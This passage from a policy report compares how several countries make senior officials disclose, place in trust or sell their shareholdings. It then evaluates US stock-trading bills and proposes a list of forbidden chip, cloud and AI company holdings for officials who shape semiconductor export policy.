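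The committee's exemptions can also be hard to follow. Lee Yong-cheol, the nominee for justice minister in November 2026, had kept about 180 million won of unlisted shares while running a city's industrial promotion agency. His team first apologised and said he had not known he needed a review. It then said he had received an official reply that the shares were unrelated to his job (Hong 2026, in the newspaper Segye Ilbo).

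### Taiwan: a trust that the owner can instruct

Taiwan is home to TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips. Taiwan's *Act on Property-Declaration by Public Servants* gives the President, ministers, mayors and the heads of state companies three months to put their Taiwan-listed shares and most land and buildings in a trust. The requirement also covers assets held by their spouses and minor children. It has no minimum value, so it applies even to a single TSMC share. Legislators do not automatically have to set up a trust, but they must report changes in the same assets every year.

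The trust isn't blind, because the official knows what is in it and can tell the trustee to buy or sell, as long as the official notifies the authorities beforehand or at the same time. The authorities then publish the instruction. Without an instruction, the trustee may sell only to pay taxes, fees or debts. These rules make secret trading difficult, but a minister with TSMC shares still gains just as much from a favourable decision.

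Publishing instructions at the time of a trade still has advantages over the American system, which allows reporting up to 45 days later. A minister who sold TSMC shares just before a new export restriction would leave a dated record. Fines for failing to set up a trust start at NT$60,000 (about $2,000) and can reach NT$2 million for repeated failures. The fine for secretly instructing the trustee is between NT$100,000 and NT$2 million, a small sum for someone making large trades.

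TSMC shares appear in the declarations. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that the wife of Tsai Ching-hsiang, then justice minister, declared 4,000 of them in 2021. They were worth roughly NT$2.5 million at the time. Nothing suggests that they affected Tsai's work, and a justice minister has little to do with chip policy.

Investment funds are a bigger gap in conflict-of-interest rules in Taiwan than elsewhere. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that President William Lai's wife had NT$11.9 million in a fund and that Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim had NT$4.5 million in one, but it does not list the funds' holdings. TSMC made up about 40% of the value of the Taiwanese stock market in late 2025, so a fund that tracked the whole market would gain about 2% if TSMC rose 5%. That is several times what an S&P 500 fund would gain from the same rise in Nvidia.

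When Taiwan's cabinet first required political appointees to use trusts in 2006, the rule did not cover the President's office, although President Chen Shui-bian said he would comply (Taipei Times, 2006). The act now names the President. A separate law on recusal treats relatives "by the second degree of kinship" as related persons, including adult children, parents and siblings. An official's adult son who ran a data-centre company would therefore count as a related person in Taiwan, but the main American conflict statute would not cover his interest.

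### Canada: Mark Carney and Brookfield

Canada's Conflict of Interest Act bars ministers, their staff and other senior appointees from holding "controlled assets", which include listed shares and stock options. They have 120 days after appointment to sell these assets or put them in a blind trust. An independent ethics commissioner supervises the process. The Act covers the Prime Minister but not ordinary members of Parliament, and it lets spouses keep their shares.

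Mark Carney chaired Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment company, until January 2025 and became Prime Minister of Canada two months later. At the end of 2024 he held options on Brookfield shares with a paper value of about US$6.8 million. He put his investments in a blind trust before he was sworn in, well ahead of the deadline. He may also be due a share of future profits from Brookfield funds he helped set up, and he can't easily sell that share.

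Brookfield has a lot to gain from compute policy. It owns data centres and power stations, and in November 2025 it announced a US$100 billion AI infrastructure programme with Nvidia as a partner. Carney's government is spending billions of dollars on AI computing power in Canada.

Carney and the commissioner agreed on a conflict-of-interest screen, which they published in July 2025. Carney's chief of staff and the country's top civil servant check the files that reach him and withhold any that would affect Brookfield, the payments company Stripe, or about 100 related businesses. The screen would stop Carney from deciding on a grant for a Brookfield data centre. It does not cover decisions that affect a broad class of companies, so he can still set a tax credit for all data centres in the country.

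Opposition Conservatives want Carney to sell everything, and argue that he knows what went into the trust. Carney says he has followed the rules and gone beyond them. Both claims are accurate. A trustee in Canada does not have to sell, so an owner who put in Brookfield options can reasonably assume that the trust still holds some. The people who run the screen also work for Carney, although they answer to the commissioner for how they run it.

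Penalties in Canada are small. The commissioner can fine an official up to C$500 for failing to report something on time. In 2017 the finance minister, Bill Morneau, paid a C$200 fine for not disclosing the company through which he owned a villa in France. He had also kept about C$20 million of shares in his family's pensions business through another company, which the act allowed because he did not hold them directly. Weeks of bad press led him to sell them.

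### Britain, the European Commission and the Netherlands

British ministers follow the Ministerial Code, a set of non-statutory rules issued by the Prime Minister. A new minister gives the department's top civil servant a full list of their own interests and those of their close family. Officials and an independent adviser then recommend how to handle each interest, which may mean selling it, putting it in a blind trust or staying out of related decisions. The government publishes the interests it considers relevant, usually without their value.

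Since 2024 the adviser has been able to open an investigation without the Prime Minister's permission, but the Prime Minister still decides on the punishment. The punishment can include dismissal, as in 2023, when Nadhim Zahawi lost his cabinet post after the adviser found that he had not properly declared a tax investigation. The code also covers Prime Ministers, though they are the final judges of their own conduct.

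The ministerial code does not apply directly to outside advisers. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in start-ups, many of them in AI. The plan, published in January 2025, called for a twentyfold increase in public computing power and special zones for data centres. Cheaper computing would help many AI start-ups, so Clifford had a conflict much like the one David Sacks had in Washington. There is no public evidence that the conflict shaped the plan, and many people without such investments wanted the same measures.

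Members of the European Commission must declare investments worth more than €10,000, and smaller ones that could cause a conflict. The Commission's President can reassign a member's file to a colleague or ask the member to sell an investment. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee examines the declarations before confirmation hearings, which gives nominees a strong reason to sell early. In 2019 the committee blocked the Hungarian and Romanian nominees over conflicts of interest.

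The same year, it narrowly cleared Thierry Breton, who had run Atos, a French company that makes supercomputers. Breton sold his Atos shares before taking a job that covered European policy on supercomputers and, later, chips.

Dutch ministers help decide where ASML may export the most advanced chipmaking machines, which no other company makes. Before taking office, a new minister must sell any business interests or hand control of them to someone else. The incoming Prime Minister reviews these interests with each candidate, and the government reports the arrangements to parliament. Breaking the rule carries no fine, so a minister who hid ASML shares would mainly risk losing the job.

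### Japan and China

Under norms the cabinet adopted in 2001, Japanese ministers should not trade shares while in office. They must place the shares they already own with a trust bank and cannot change the contract until they leave office. They publish their assets, and those of their spouse and dependent children, when they take office and when they leave. As in Taiwan, the trust prevents trading but leaves the conflict of interest in place. The government has given large subsidies to Rapidus, a new chipmaker whose shareholders include Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, so a minister with Sony shares in trust would still own part of a company that benefits.

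A separate law covers civil servants, and the National Public Service Ethics Board examines senior officials' reports of share transactions. Breaking the norms for ministers carries no legal penalty.

China makes senior officials report their shares and other investments to the Communist Party's personnel departments, under rules last revised in 2017. The reports are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether an official who decides on purchases of Nvidia chips owns shares in a Chinese competitor.

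### What a comparison can show

These countries show that a government can function when its leader has to sell shares or hand them to a trustee, but they can't show that such a rule leads to better chip policy. Korea differs from the United States in its courts, its press and the size of its companies, and any of these could affect how officials behave. A prime minister can also move a minister who has a conflict of interest to another department within a day, while an American President needs the Senate to confirm a new cabinet secretary.

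Researchers would learn more by comparing officials within one country. Korean officials with 29 million won of shares are probably much like those with 31 million, but only the second group has to act. If many officials report totals just under the 30 million won limit, some are probably selling shares to avoid a review. Researchers could also compare the two groups' later decisions, although probably few officials who work on chips have holdings close enough to the limit.

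The table compares the main rules for ministers and other senior officials.

| | Who is covered | May they keep shares? | Deadline | Who decides | Penalty | Head of government included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Ministers, senior aides, legislators, mayors; also spouse, parents and children | Up to 30 million won in total, or more if unrelated to the job; foreign shares exempt as of 2025 | 2 months | Review committee | Up to 1 year in prison, or a fine | Yes |
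| Taiwan | President, ministers, mayors, heads of state companies; also spouse and minor children | Yes, in a trust they can openly instruct | 3 months | Set by law | Fines up to NT$2 million | Yes |
| Canada | Ministers, their staff, senior appointees | Only in a blind trust | 120 days | Ethics commissioner | Up to C$500 for late reporting | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, who also declare family interests | Yes, if the conflict is managed | On appointment | Prime Minister, with an independent adviser | Up to dismissal | Yes, but judges own case |
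| European Commission | Commissioners, who also declare some family interests | Yes, unless asked to sell | Declaration before hearing | Commission President, after Parliament's check | Court can remove them or cut their pension | Yes |
| Japan | Ministers and their deputies | Yes, in a trust, with no trading | On taking office | Set by cabinet norms | None in law | Yes |
| Netherlands | Ministers and state secretaries | Yes, if someone else controls them | Before taking office | Incoming Prime Minister and the candidate | None in law | Yes |

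## Which disclosure and divestment rules would protect chip policy

Chip policy would probably benefit most from a published list of chip, cloud and AI companies whose shares the officials in charge may not own. Several American agencies have similar rules for the industries they regulate. BIS does not appear to have such a rule, though the Commerce Department could adopt one without waiting for Congress. The bills that have come closest to becoming law would restrict members of Congress but not anyone who works at BIS.

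### Faster and more exact disclosure

The mildest reform would require officials to report trades within two business days, as company executives must, and to give exact amounts instead of ranges. It could also require them to report the time of each trade and who ordered it, which would have settled much of the argument over President Trump's Nvidia purchases.

Better reports would help investigators catch trading on confidential information. Reporting exact amounts would also let outsiders check whether a senior BIS official's Nvidia shares are below the $25,000 limit for work on a general rule. But an official who reports a large holding and keeps it still has the same reason to favour Nvidia.

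Officials could still report late or let an adult son or daughter own the shares. Late reports would be rarer if brokers sent their records straight to the ethics office. The disclosure rules would do little harm as long as agencies could withhold the forms of staff in intelligence posts.

The evidence for relying on disclosure alone is weak. Senators traded less after the STOCK Act, but possibly for other reasons. In experiments, disclosure improved advice only when advisers responded by giving up the conflicting interest. Faster disclosure should therefore work better for listed shares, which an official can sell in minutes, than for a stake in a private AI company, which is harder to sell.

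### Notice before a trade

The Stop Insider Trading Act, H.R. 7008, would make members of Congress announce a sale 7 to 14 days beforehand, according to the Committee on House Administration's *House Passes Chairman Steil's Stop Insider Trading Act* (2026). Seven days' notice would have been just long enough to stop a senator from selling before Nvidia's shares fell in April 2025. The fall came a week after the government told the company about the H20 licence requirement, so a senator who heard the news that day and filed a notice at once could not have sold until the day of the fall.

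A week's notice is too short for most chip decisions, because officials often work on a rule for months. Members could also get around the notice requirement. Nothing in the published summaries of H.R. 7008 obliges them to go through with an announced sale, so they could file a new notice every week and always be free to sell. Reporters would spot the pattern, but it might not break the law.

The Federal Reserve's 2022 trading rules are stricter. Senior officials must get approval for a purchase or sale and give 45 days' notice, which they can't withdraw. They must keep each investment for at least a year and may not trade when markets are under unusual stress. Under a 45-day rule, the senator in the H20 example could not have sold until late May, when Nvidia's shares had more than recovered.

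Requiring approval alone is much less useful than requiring a long wait, because an ethics officer who approves a sale usually doesn't know what the seller has heard. According to the SEC, its staff's well-timed sales had all been approved.

Requiring advance notice of trades costs the government little but inconveniences officials, who must plan weeks ahead if they need to sell shares to buy a house. Like faster disclosure, it does not address conflicts of interest from shares that an official keeps.

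### Recusal with a public record

Recusal lets officials keep their investments but bars them from decisions that could affect those investments. Recusals often go unrecorded, so the Commerce Department could publish a register listing the companies each chip official is recused from and the colleague who handles those decisions instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps licence applications confidential, so the register should name the companies but not the applications.

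A recused official could still give a colleague an informal opinion, and junior staff who know what their boss owns may act in the boss's interest without hearing one. Recusal also works badly when one company dominates an industry. A chip specialist who can't work on anything that affects Nvidia has little left to do, so the government pays for expertise it can't use.

There is little direct evidence on whether a public register changes behaviour. Canada's published conflict-of-interest screen for Mark Carney at least shows that a government can run such a screen for its leader.

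### Bans on buying

H.R. 7008 would also stop members of Congress, their spouses and their dependent children from buying shares in listed companies, but they could keep the shares they already own.

A ban on buying does the most good when it starts before the official has built up a stake. President Trump's accounts held between $615,000 and $1.3 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2024. Without further trades, the rise in the share price would have taken that to roughly $1 million to $2.1 million by August 2026, but the accounts held between $13 million and $62 million. A ban that started now would do much less good, because he could keep the larger stake.

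A ban on buying chip stocks while in office could discourage officials from selling the shares they already own. Someone who expects Nvidia to keep rising will hesitate to sell if they can't buy the shares back until they leave office.

A purchase ban would also fail to prevent much of the profit from confidential information, because the suspicious trades by SEC staff and by senators in 2020 were mostly sales. Congressional leaders are a partial exception, since their purchases did well too.

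H.R. 7008 covers only securities issued by publicly traded companies, so a member could still buy into a private AI start-up. It also exempts investments in a trust if the member's family has no authority over the trust or its trustee.

The Federal Reserve's ban on buying individual shares and sector funds has not prevented every forbidden trade, but disclosure has exposed some. A form released in 2025 showed that the household of Adriana Kugler, a former Fed governor, had traded individual shares while she was in office. According to the form, her husband had made certain trades without her knowledge and had not meant to break any rules.

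### Lists of forbidden holdings

An agency can forbid its staff to own shares in the industry it regulates, regardless of which cases they work on. The ban removes the financial motive as well as the opportunity to trade, and staff can still invest in everything else.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one of the broadest bans on stock ownership. Employees who file financial disclosure reports, along with their spouses and minor children, generally may not own shares in a "significantly regulated" company. That usually means a company that gets at least 10% of its sales from products the FDA regulates. The ban does not apply to special government employees.

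The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bars certain staff and their families from owning securities in companies on a published list, which includes the owners of nuclear power stations. The SEC forbids its employees to own securities in firms it regulates directly, such as stockbrokers and exchanges. Employees need clearance before each trade in other companies' shares and must usually keep the shares for six months. The Federal Reserve Act has long barred members of the Fed's board from owning bank shares.

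BIS does not appear to have an equivalent. An agency can ban a type of investment through a supplemental ethics regulation, which OGE must approve. The Code of Federal Regulations contains such regulations from dozens of agencies but none from the Commerce Department. The department can already order an employee to sell a holding that would keep them out of work central to their job, but it has to make that finding person by person.

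Senate committee employees must generally sell "substantial holdings" that their committee's actions may directly affect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2026). Senators may keep such holdings, so an aide who helps draft an export bill may have to sell Nvidia shares that the committee's chair can keep.

H.R. 1756, the Stop Politicians Profiting from War Act, would ban members of Congress from owning interests in defence contractors. It would be a useful model for a chip rule, but that rule would need to define the covered companies carefully. The bill covers companies that have performed a Defense Department contract in the previous five years, which, read literally, would include Microsoft and thousands of small suppliers.

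Staff can get round a list of banned stocks by buying shares in a company that is not on it yet, or in one whose fortunes depend on a company that is. The FDA's experience suggests that a ban need not stop an agency from recruiting specialists, though some will turn the job down. There is no good before-and-after study of whether these bans changed agencies' decisions, so the case for them rests on the reasoning that an official who owns no chip shares can't gain from their price.

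### Blind trusts

A qualified blind trust must meet conditions set in federal law. The ethics office must approve the trustee and the trust agreement. The trustee must be independent of the owner and must decide what to buy and sell without consulting them. The owner learns the trust's total value and income but not what it holds, and may send the trustee only limited written messages, such as a preference for income over growth.

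An official who sets up a blind trust still knows what went into it. Suppose an official puts $500,000 of Nvidia shares into one on 1 March. On 2 March the official knows that the trust almost certainly still holds them, so the shares continue to count as the official's own under section 208 until the trustee reports that it has sold them or that they are worth less than $1,000. If that report comes in June, the official has to stay out of Nvidia's licence applications until then. The trustee may later buy Nvidia shares again without the official knowing.

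The trustee does not have to sell the original shares. Assets must normally be free of restrictions on sale before they can go into the trust, which excludes many venture stakes.

Federal law also allows a diversified trust, which counts as blind from the first day. No company may make up more than 5% of the trust and no sector more than 20%, and the trust may not hold companies with substantial activities in the official's main area of work. A BIS official would have to sell any chip shares before setting one up.

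By that point, most people would do better to buy an index fund. A blind trust needs a lawyer, a trustee and continuing fees, which helps explain why OGE had not certified one since before 2014. H.R. 396 would require members of Congress to use blind trusts, while the HONEST Act and the Restore Trust in Congress Act would make members sell what their trusts hold.

Weak definitions can also undermine a stock ban. When House Democratic leaders proposed one in 2022, Shaw, of the news site Sludge, quoted a former federal ethics official's warning that the proposal would authorise "fake blind trusts in every branch of government."

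### Selling everything, and the tax bill

The strictest rule requires officials to sell all their individual shares and put the money in broad funds or government bonds. This removes nearly all the motive to favour one chip company, and the opportunity to trade its shares.

Tax can make a sale expensive. An official who bought Nvidia shares for $50,000 and sold them for $500,000 would owe about $107,000 in tax at the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains.

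A certificate of divestiture lets executive branch officials defer capital gains tax when they have to sell an asset to comply with a conflict-of-interest rule. The Office of Government Ethics can issue the certificate, but the official must get it before selling, then reinvest the proceeds within 60 days in government securities or an approved diversified fund. The new investment takes on the old asset's purchase price for tax purposes, so the official pays tax on the original gain when they eventually sell it.

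The Treasury may wait decades for the tax, and may never collect it if the official keeps the fund until death, because heirs usually owe no tax on earlier gains. Critics can fairly call this a perk for the rich. Henry Paulson sold nearly $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares under these rules when he became Treasury Secretary in 2006. But without the certificate, people with large gains would have a much stronger reason to refuse office or ask for a waiver.

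Members of Congress can't get a certificate. Neither can special government employees, who are often the people with the most awkward investments.

Officials could evade a duty to sell by transferring shares to adult children or keeping an asset the law exempts. South Korea's experience suggests that such a rule does make officials sell, but also deters some founders from taking office.

### The bills in Congress

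The House passed H.R. 7008 by 232 votes to 198 on 22 July 2026, with 13 Democrats in favour (NOTUS, *House Lawmakers Pass Bill Restricting Congressional Stock Trading*, 2026). The bill failed in the Senate on 30 September, when a motion to take it up got 53 of the 60 votes it needed (Roll Call, *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate*, 2026).

Representative Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, then reintroduced the bill. *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that Republican leaders pulled a vote on 1 December because some of their own members thought the bill too weak. On 4 December Steil published a revision that adds the President, the Vice President and Supreme Court justices. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, published a rival bill that covers more officials in the government and courts and bans trading in cryptocurrency. Both sponsors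 expect a vote, and Luna expects hers on 9 December (WGAU's *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, Supreme Court* (2026)). The House had not voted on either bill by 5 December.

The table compares the main proposals. All of them also cover spouses and dependent children.

| Bill | Officials covered | Shares they already own | Penalty | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
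| Stop Insider Trading Act (H.R. 7008) | Members of Congress | May keep; must announce sales | $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever is greater, plus any gain | Passed House, blocked in Senate |
| Steil's December revision | Members, President, Vice President, justices | May keep; must announce sales | Financial penalties | House vote expected |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act (H.R. 5106) | Members of Congress | Must sell within 180 days, or 90 for new members | 10% of the investment's value plus any profit | No committee hearing |
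| Restore Trust in Government Act (H.R. 6731) | Members, President, Vice President | The same | The same | Referred to committees |
| HONEST Act (S. 1498) | Members, President, Vice President | Must sell | A month's pay or 10% of each unsold investment, whichever is greater | Passed committee, no Senate vote |

None of the five would cover a BIS licensing officer or a White House adviser. Luna's bill and a Senate bill, S. 2877, might cover some such officials. S. 2877 would ban the officials it covers from holding individual shares or sitting on company boards, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to ban stock trading for certain senior Government officials*.

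The stricter bills have gaps too. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–19* (2026) includes a draft of the Restore Trust in Government Act that exempts any interest in a "small business concern". Many AI start-ups might qualify, even if their backers expect to make a lot of money. H.R. 1908, another divestment bill, has a better test because it exempts a small business only if it presents no conflict of interest. But it also allows five years, longer than a presidential term, to divest from complex investments such as hedge funds.

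### Objections and replies

Opponents of compulsory sales argue that existing owners did nothing wrong. A member of Congress may have bought Nvidia shares years before running for office, or a spouse may have earned them at work. That is a good reason to give owners time to sell, a market price and tax deferral, but a weaker reason to let them keep the shares, since executive branch staff who bought theirs just as innocently may have to sell or recuse themselves.

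The House Ethics Manual gives another objection to forced sales. Members vote on every part of the economy, so they can't avoid one industry as a regulator can, and they should not "be expected to fully strip themselves of worldly goods". It also says that forced sales might cut members off from the economic interests of the people they represent. But members who own broad funds and a house still have a personal stake in how the economy performs, and lose only their extra stake in particular companies.

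The constitutional doubts about a duty to sell are more serious. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't add to the Constitution's qualifications for its own members, and a President could make the same argument about the presidency. Supporters can reply that a duty to sell regulates conduct in office and doesn't stop anyone from running or taking office. Presidents already obey a statute that requires them to disclose their investments. A court would probably accept a general ban on owning individual shares more readily than a law that stopped a President from making chip decisions, but no court has ruled on either.

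Republicans and Democrats also disagree about whom to cover first. In December 2025 Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, defended a bill limited to Congress by saying, "The executive branch has rules" (The Washington Times, 2025). That is true of BIS staff but not of the President, whom the main conflict statute exempts. Campaign Legal Center wants the strongest rules for all elected officials, though it also supported the version limited to Congress.

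Steil accuses opponents of making "Goldilocks arguments", in which every bill is either too strict or too weak. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican behind the HONEST Act, considers H.R. 7008 too mild but better than nothing. That view is reasonable if stronger rules can follow. But Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, has promised that the new House will pass a comprehensive ban in January, and passing a weak law in December could reduce the pressure for a stronger one.

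The July bill also failed because House Republicans had added an unrelated requirement that voters show photo identification. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said she supported both voter identification and a trading ban but opposed this bill as a dishonest attempt at either. Senate Republican leader John Thune accused Democrats of refusing to "take yes for an answer". The Senate vote is therefore a poor guide to how many senators would support a trading ban on its own.

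### A rule for chip policy

A workable rule would combine a list of forbidden holdings with faster disclosure and public recusals. It should cover everyone, including special government employees, who works on chip exports or large data centres at BIS, the departments that review licences, the Treasury and the White House. The Commerce Department could apply the rule to BIS staff by regulation, with OGE's approval. The President could extend it to the rest of the executive branch by order, but only a statute could bind Congress and future Presidents.

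The list would include companies that earn at least 10% of their sales from AI chips, the memory inside them, the machines that make them, or renting out computing power. A sales test alone would miss Meta, which buys many chips but rents out little computing power, so the list should also include developers of leading AI models and any company with more than 1.2 billion TPP of computing power. That is 100 times the data-centre threshold in the November rule, or about 76,000 H200s. Private funds with more than 10% of their money in companies on the list would also count. The list would exclude electricity suppliers because most chip decisions affect them too indirectly.

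Officials could keep diversified index funds but not semiconductor or technology funds. The test should be whether a fund has a policy of concentrating on one industry, as in the Restore Trust bills. A limit on the percentage a fund invests in chip and cloud companies would not work, because the biggest ones made up more than a quarter of the S&P 500 in late 2025. The bills also exclude funds that concentrate on a single foreign country, which is sensible here because a Taiwan fund may be invested largely in TSMC.

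Spouses and dependent children would follow the same rule. Adult children, parents and siblings could keep their investments, but officials would have to declare any large interests they know these relatives hold in companies, and recuse themselves from decisions that specially benefit those companies. A sale to a relative or a relative's trust would not count as divestment, so Howard Lutnick's transfer of Cantor to trusts for his children would not have qualified.

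New officials should sell conflicting holdings before they see confidential chip files. Those already in the job should sell in equal parts on dates fixed in advance, so that they can't choose a favorable moment. Everyone would have 90 days to sell, or up to a year for private stakes if the ethics office allowed it, and would stay out of chip decisions until they had sold.

Waivers would need OGE's agreement, expire after six months and never cover a decision about a named company. The government would publish each one within a week, with the value of the investment in dollars. An official's wealth would not justify a waiver.

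Brokers would send officials' trading records to the ethics office, and each year the inspector general would compare a random sample of licence files with officials' holdings. The penalty for a breach would be 10% of the investment's value ($50,000 on a $500,000 holding) plus any profit, as in the Restore Trust bills.

### Four officials under the rule

A BIS licensing officer might own $20,000 of Nvidia shares bought for $3,000, $10,000 in a semiconductor fund and $60,000 in an S&P 500 fund. Today the officer can't handle Nvidia's licence without a waiver but can help write an industry-wide chip rule. Under the new divestment rule, the officer would sell the Nvidia shares and the semiconductor fund. A certificate of divestiture would defer about $2,550 of tax on the Nvidia gain, at a 15% rate. The officer would keep the S&P 500 fund and could then work on both the licence and the chip rule.

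**A part-time adviser** has $40 million in a venture fund with stakes in 300 start-ups, many of them in AI. Selling would be slow and costly, and as a special government employee the adviser could not get a certificate of divestiture. The adviser would still have to leave the fund before working on chips. Until then, the government could invite the adviser to speak openly for the industry, without access to draft rules or licence files.

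The government would lose the most expertise by applying the rule here, because few investors would give up a fund for a temporary job. Congress could reduce that loss by making special government employees eligible for certificates of divestiture. It should not rely on undisclosed waivers instead, since an adviser with hundreds of AI investments has a stake in nearly every compute decision.

In a hypothetical case, a senator owns $300,000 of Nvidia shares, and the senator's husband benefits from a family trust that holds Microsoft shares. H.R. 7008 would let the senator keep the Nvidia shares and vote on a Blackwell ban. The stricter rule would give the senator 180 days to sell, as the Restore Trust bills do, and would let the senator vote throughout that period.

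The trust is a harder case. The Restore Trust in Government Act would let an ethics office exempt it if a relative had set it up and neither the senator nor the husband had put investments into it or could direct or replace the trustee. This exemption is fair to a spouse who can't force a sale. The senator should still have to disclose the Microsoft shares, because the household would gain if their price rose.

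A President has the largest stake and the least supervision. A President with $62 million of Nvidia stock, the top of the range estimated for President Trump in August 2026, would gain $3.1 million if the stock rose 5%. If the same money were in an S&P 500 fund with 6% in Nvidia, that rise would add about $186,000. The White House says President Trump's accounts are managed to copy market indexes. If so, he could switch to ordinary index funds and give up very little.

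Enforcement would be difficult because the President can dismiss the director of OGE and the Attorney General. Congress could ask GAO to audit the President's accounts and publish the results. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give the head of GAO power to execute the law, so GAO could not impose the fine. A court might have to collect it after the President left office.

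A list of companies would also miss the Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, since the family's crypto business does not make chips or rent out computing power. H.R. 3573 comes closer, because it would bar the officials it covers, their spouses, their children and their children's spouses from being an officer, director or owner of a company that issues digital assets. A better rule for chip policy would bar officials who decide on chip exports, and their close relatives, from accepting an investment in any kind of business from a foreign government, or from a person or company it controls, while that government was seeking American chips.
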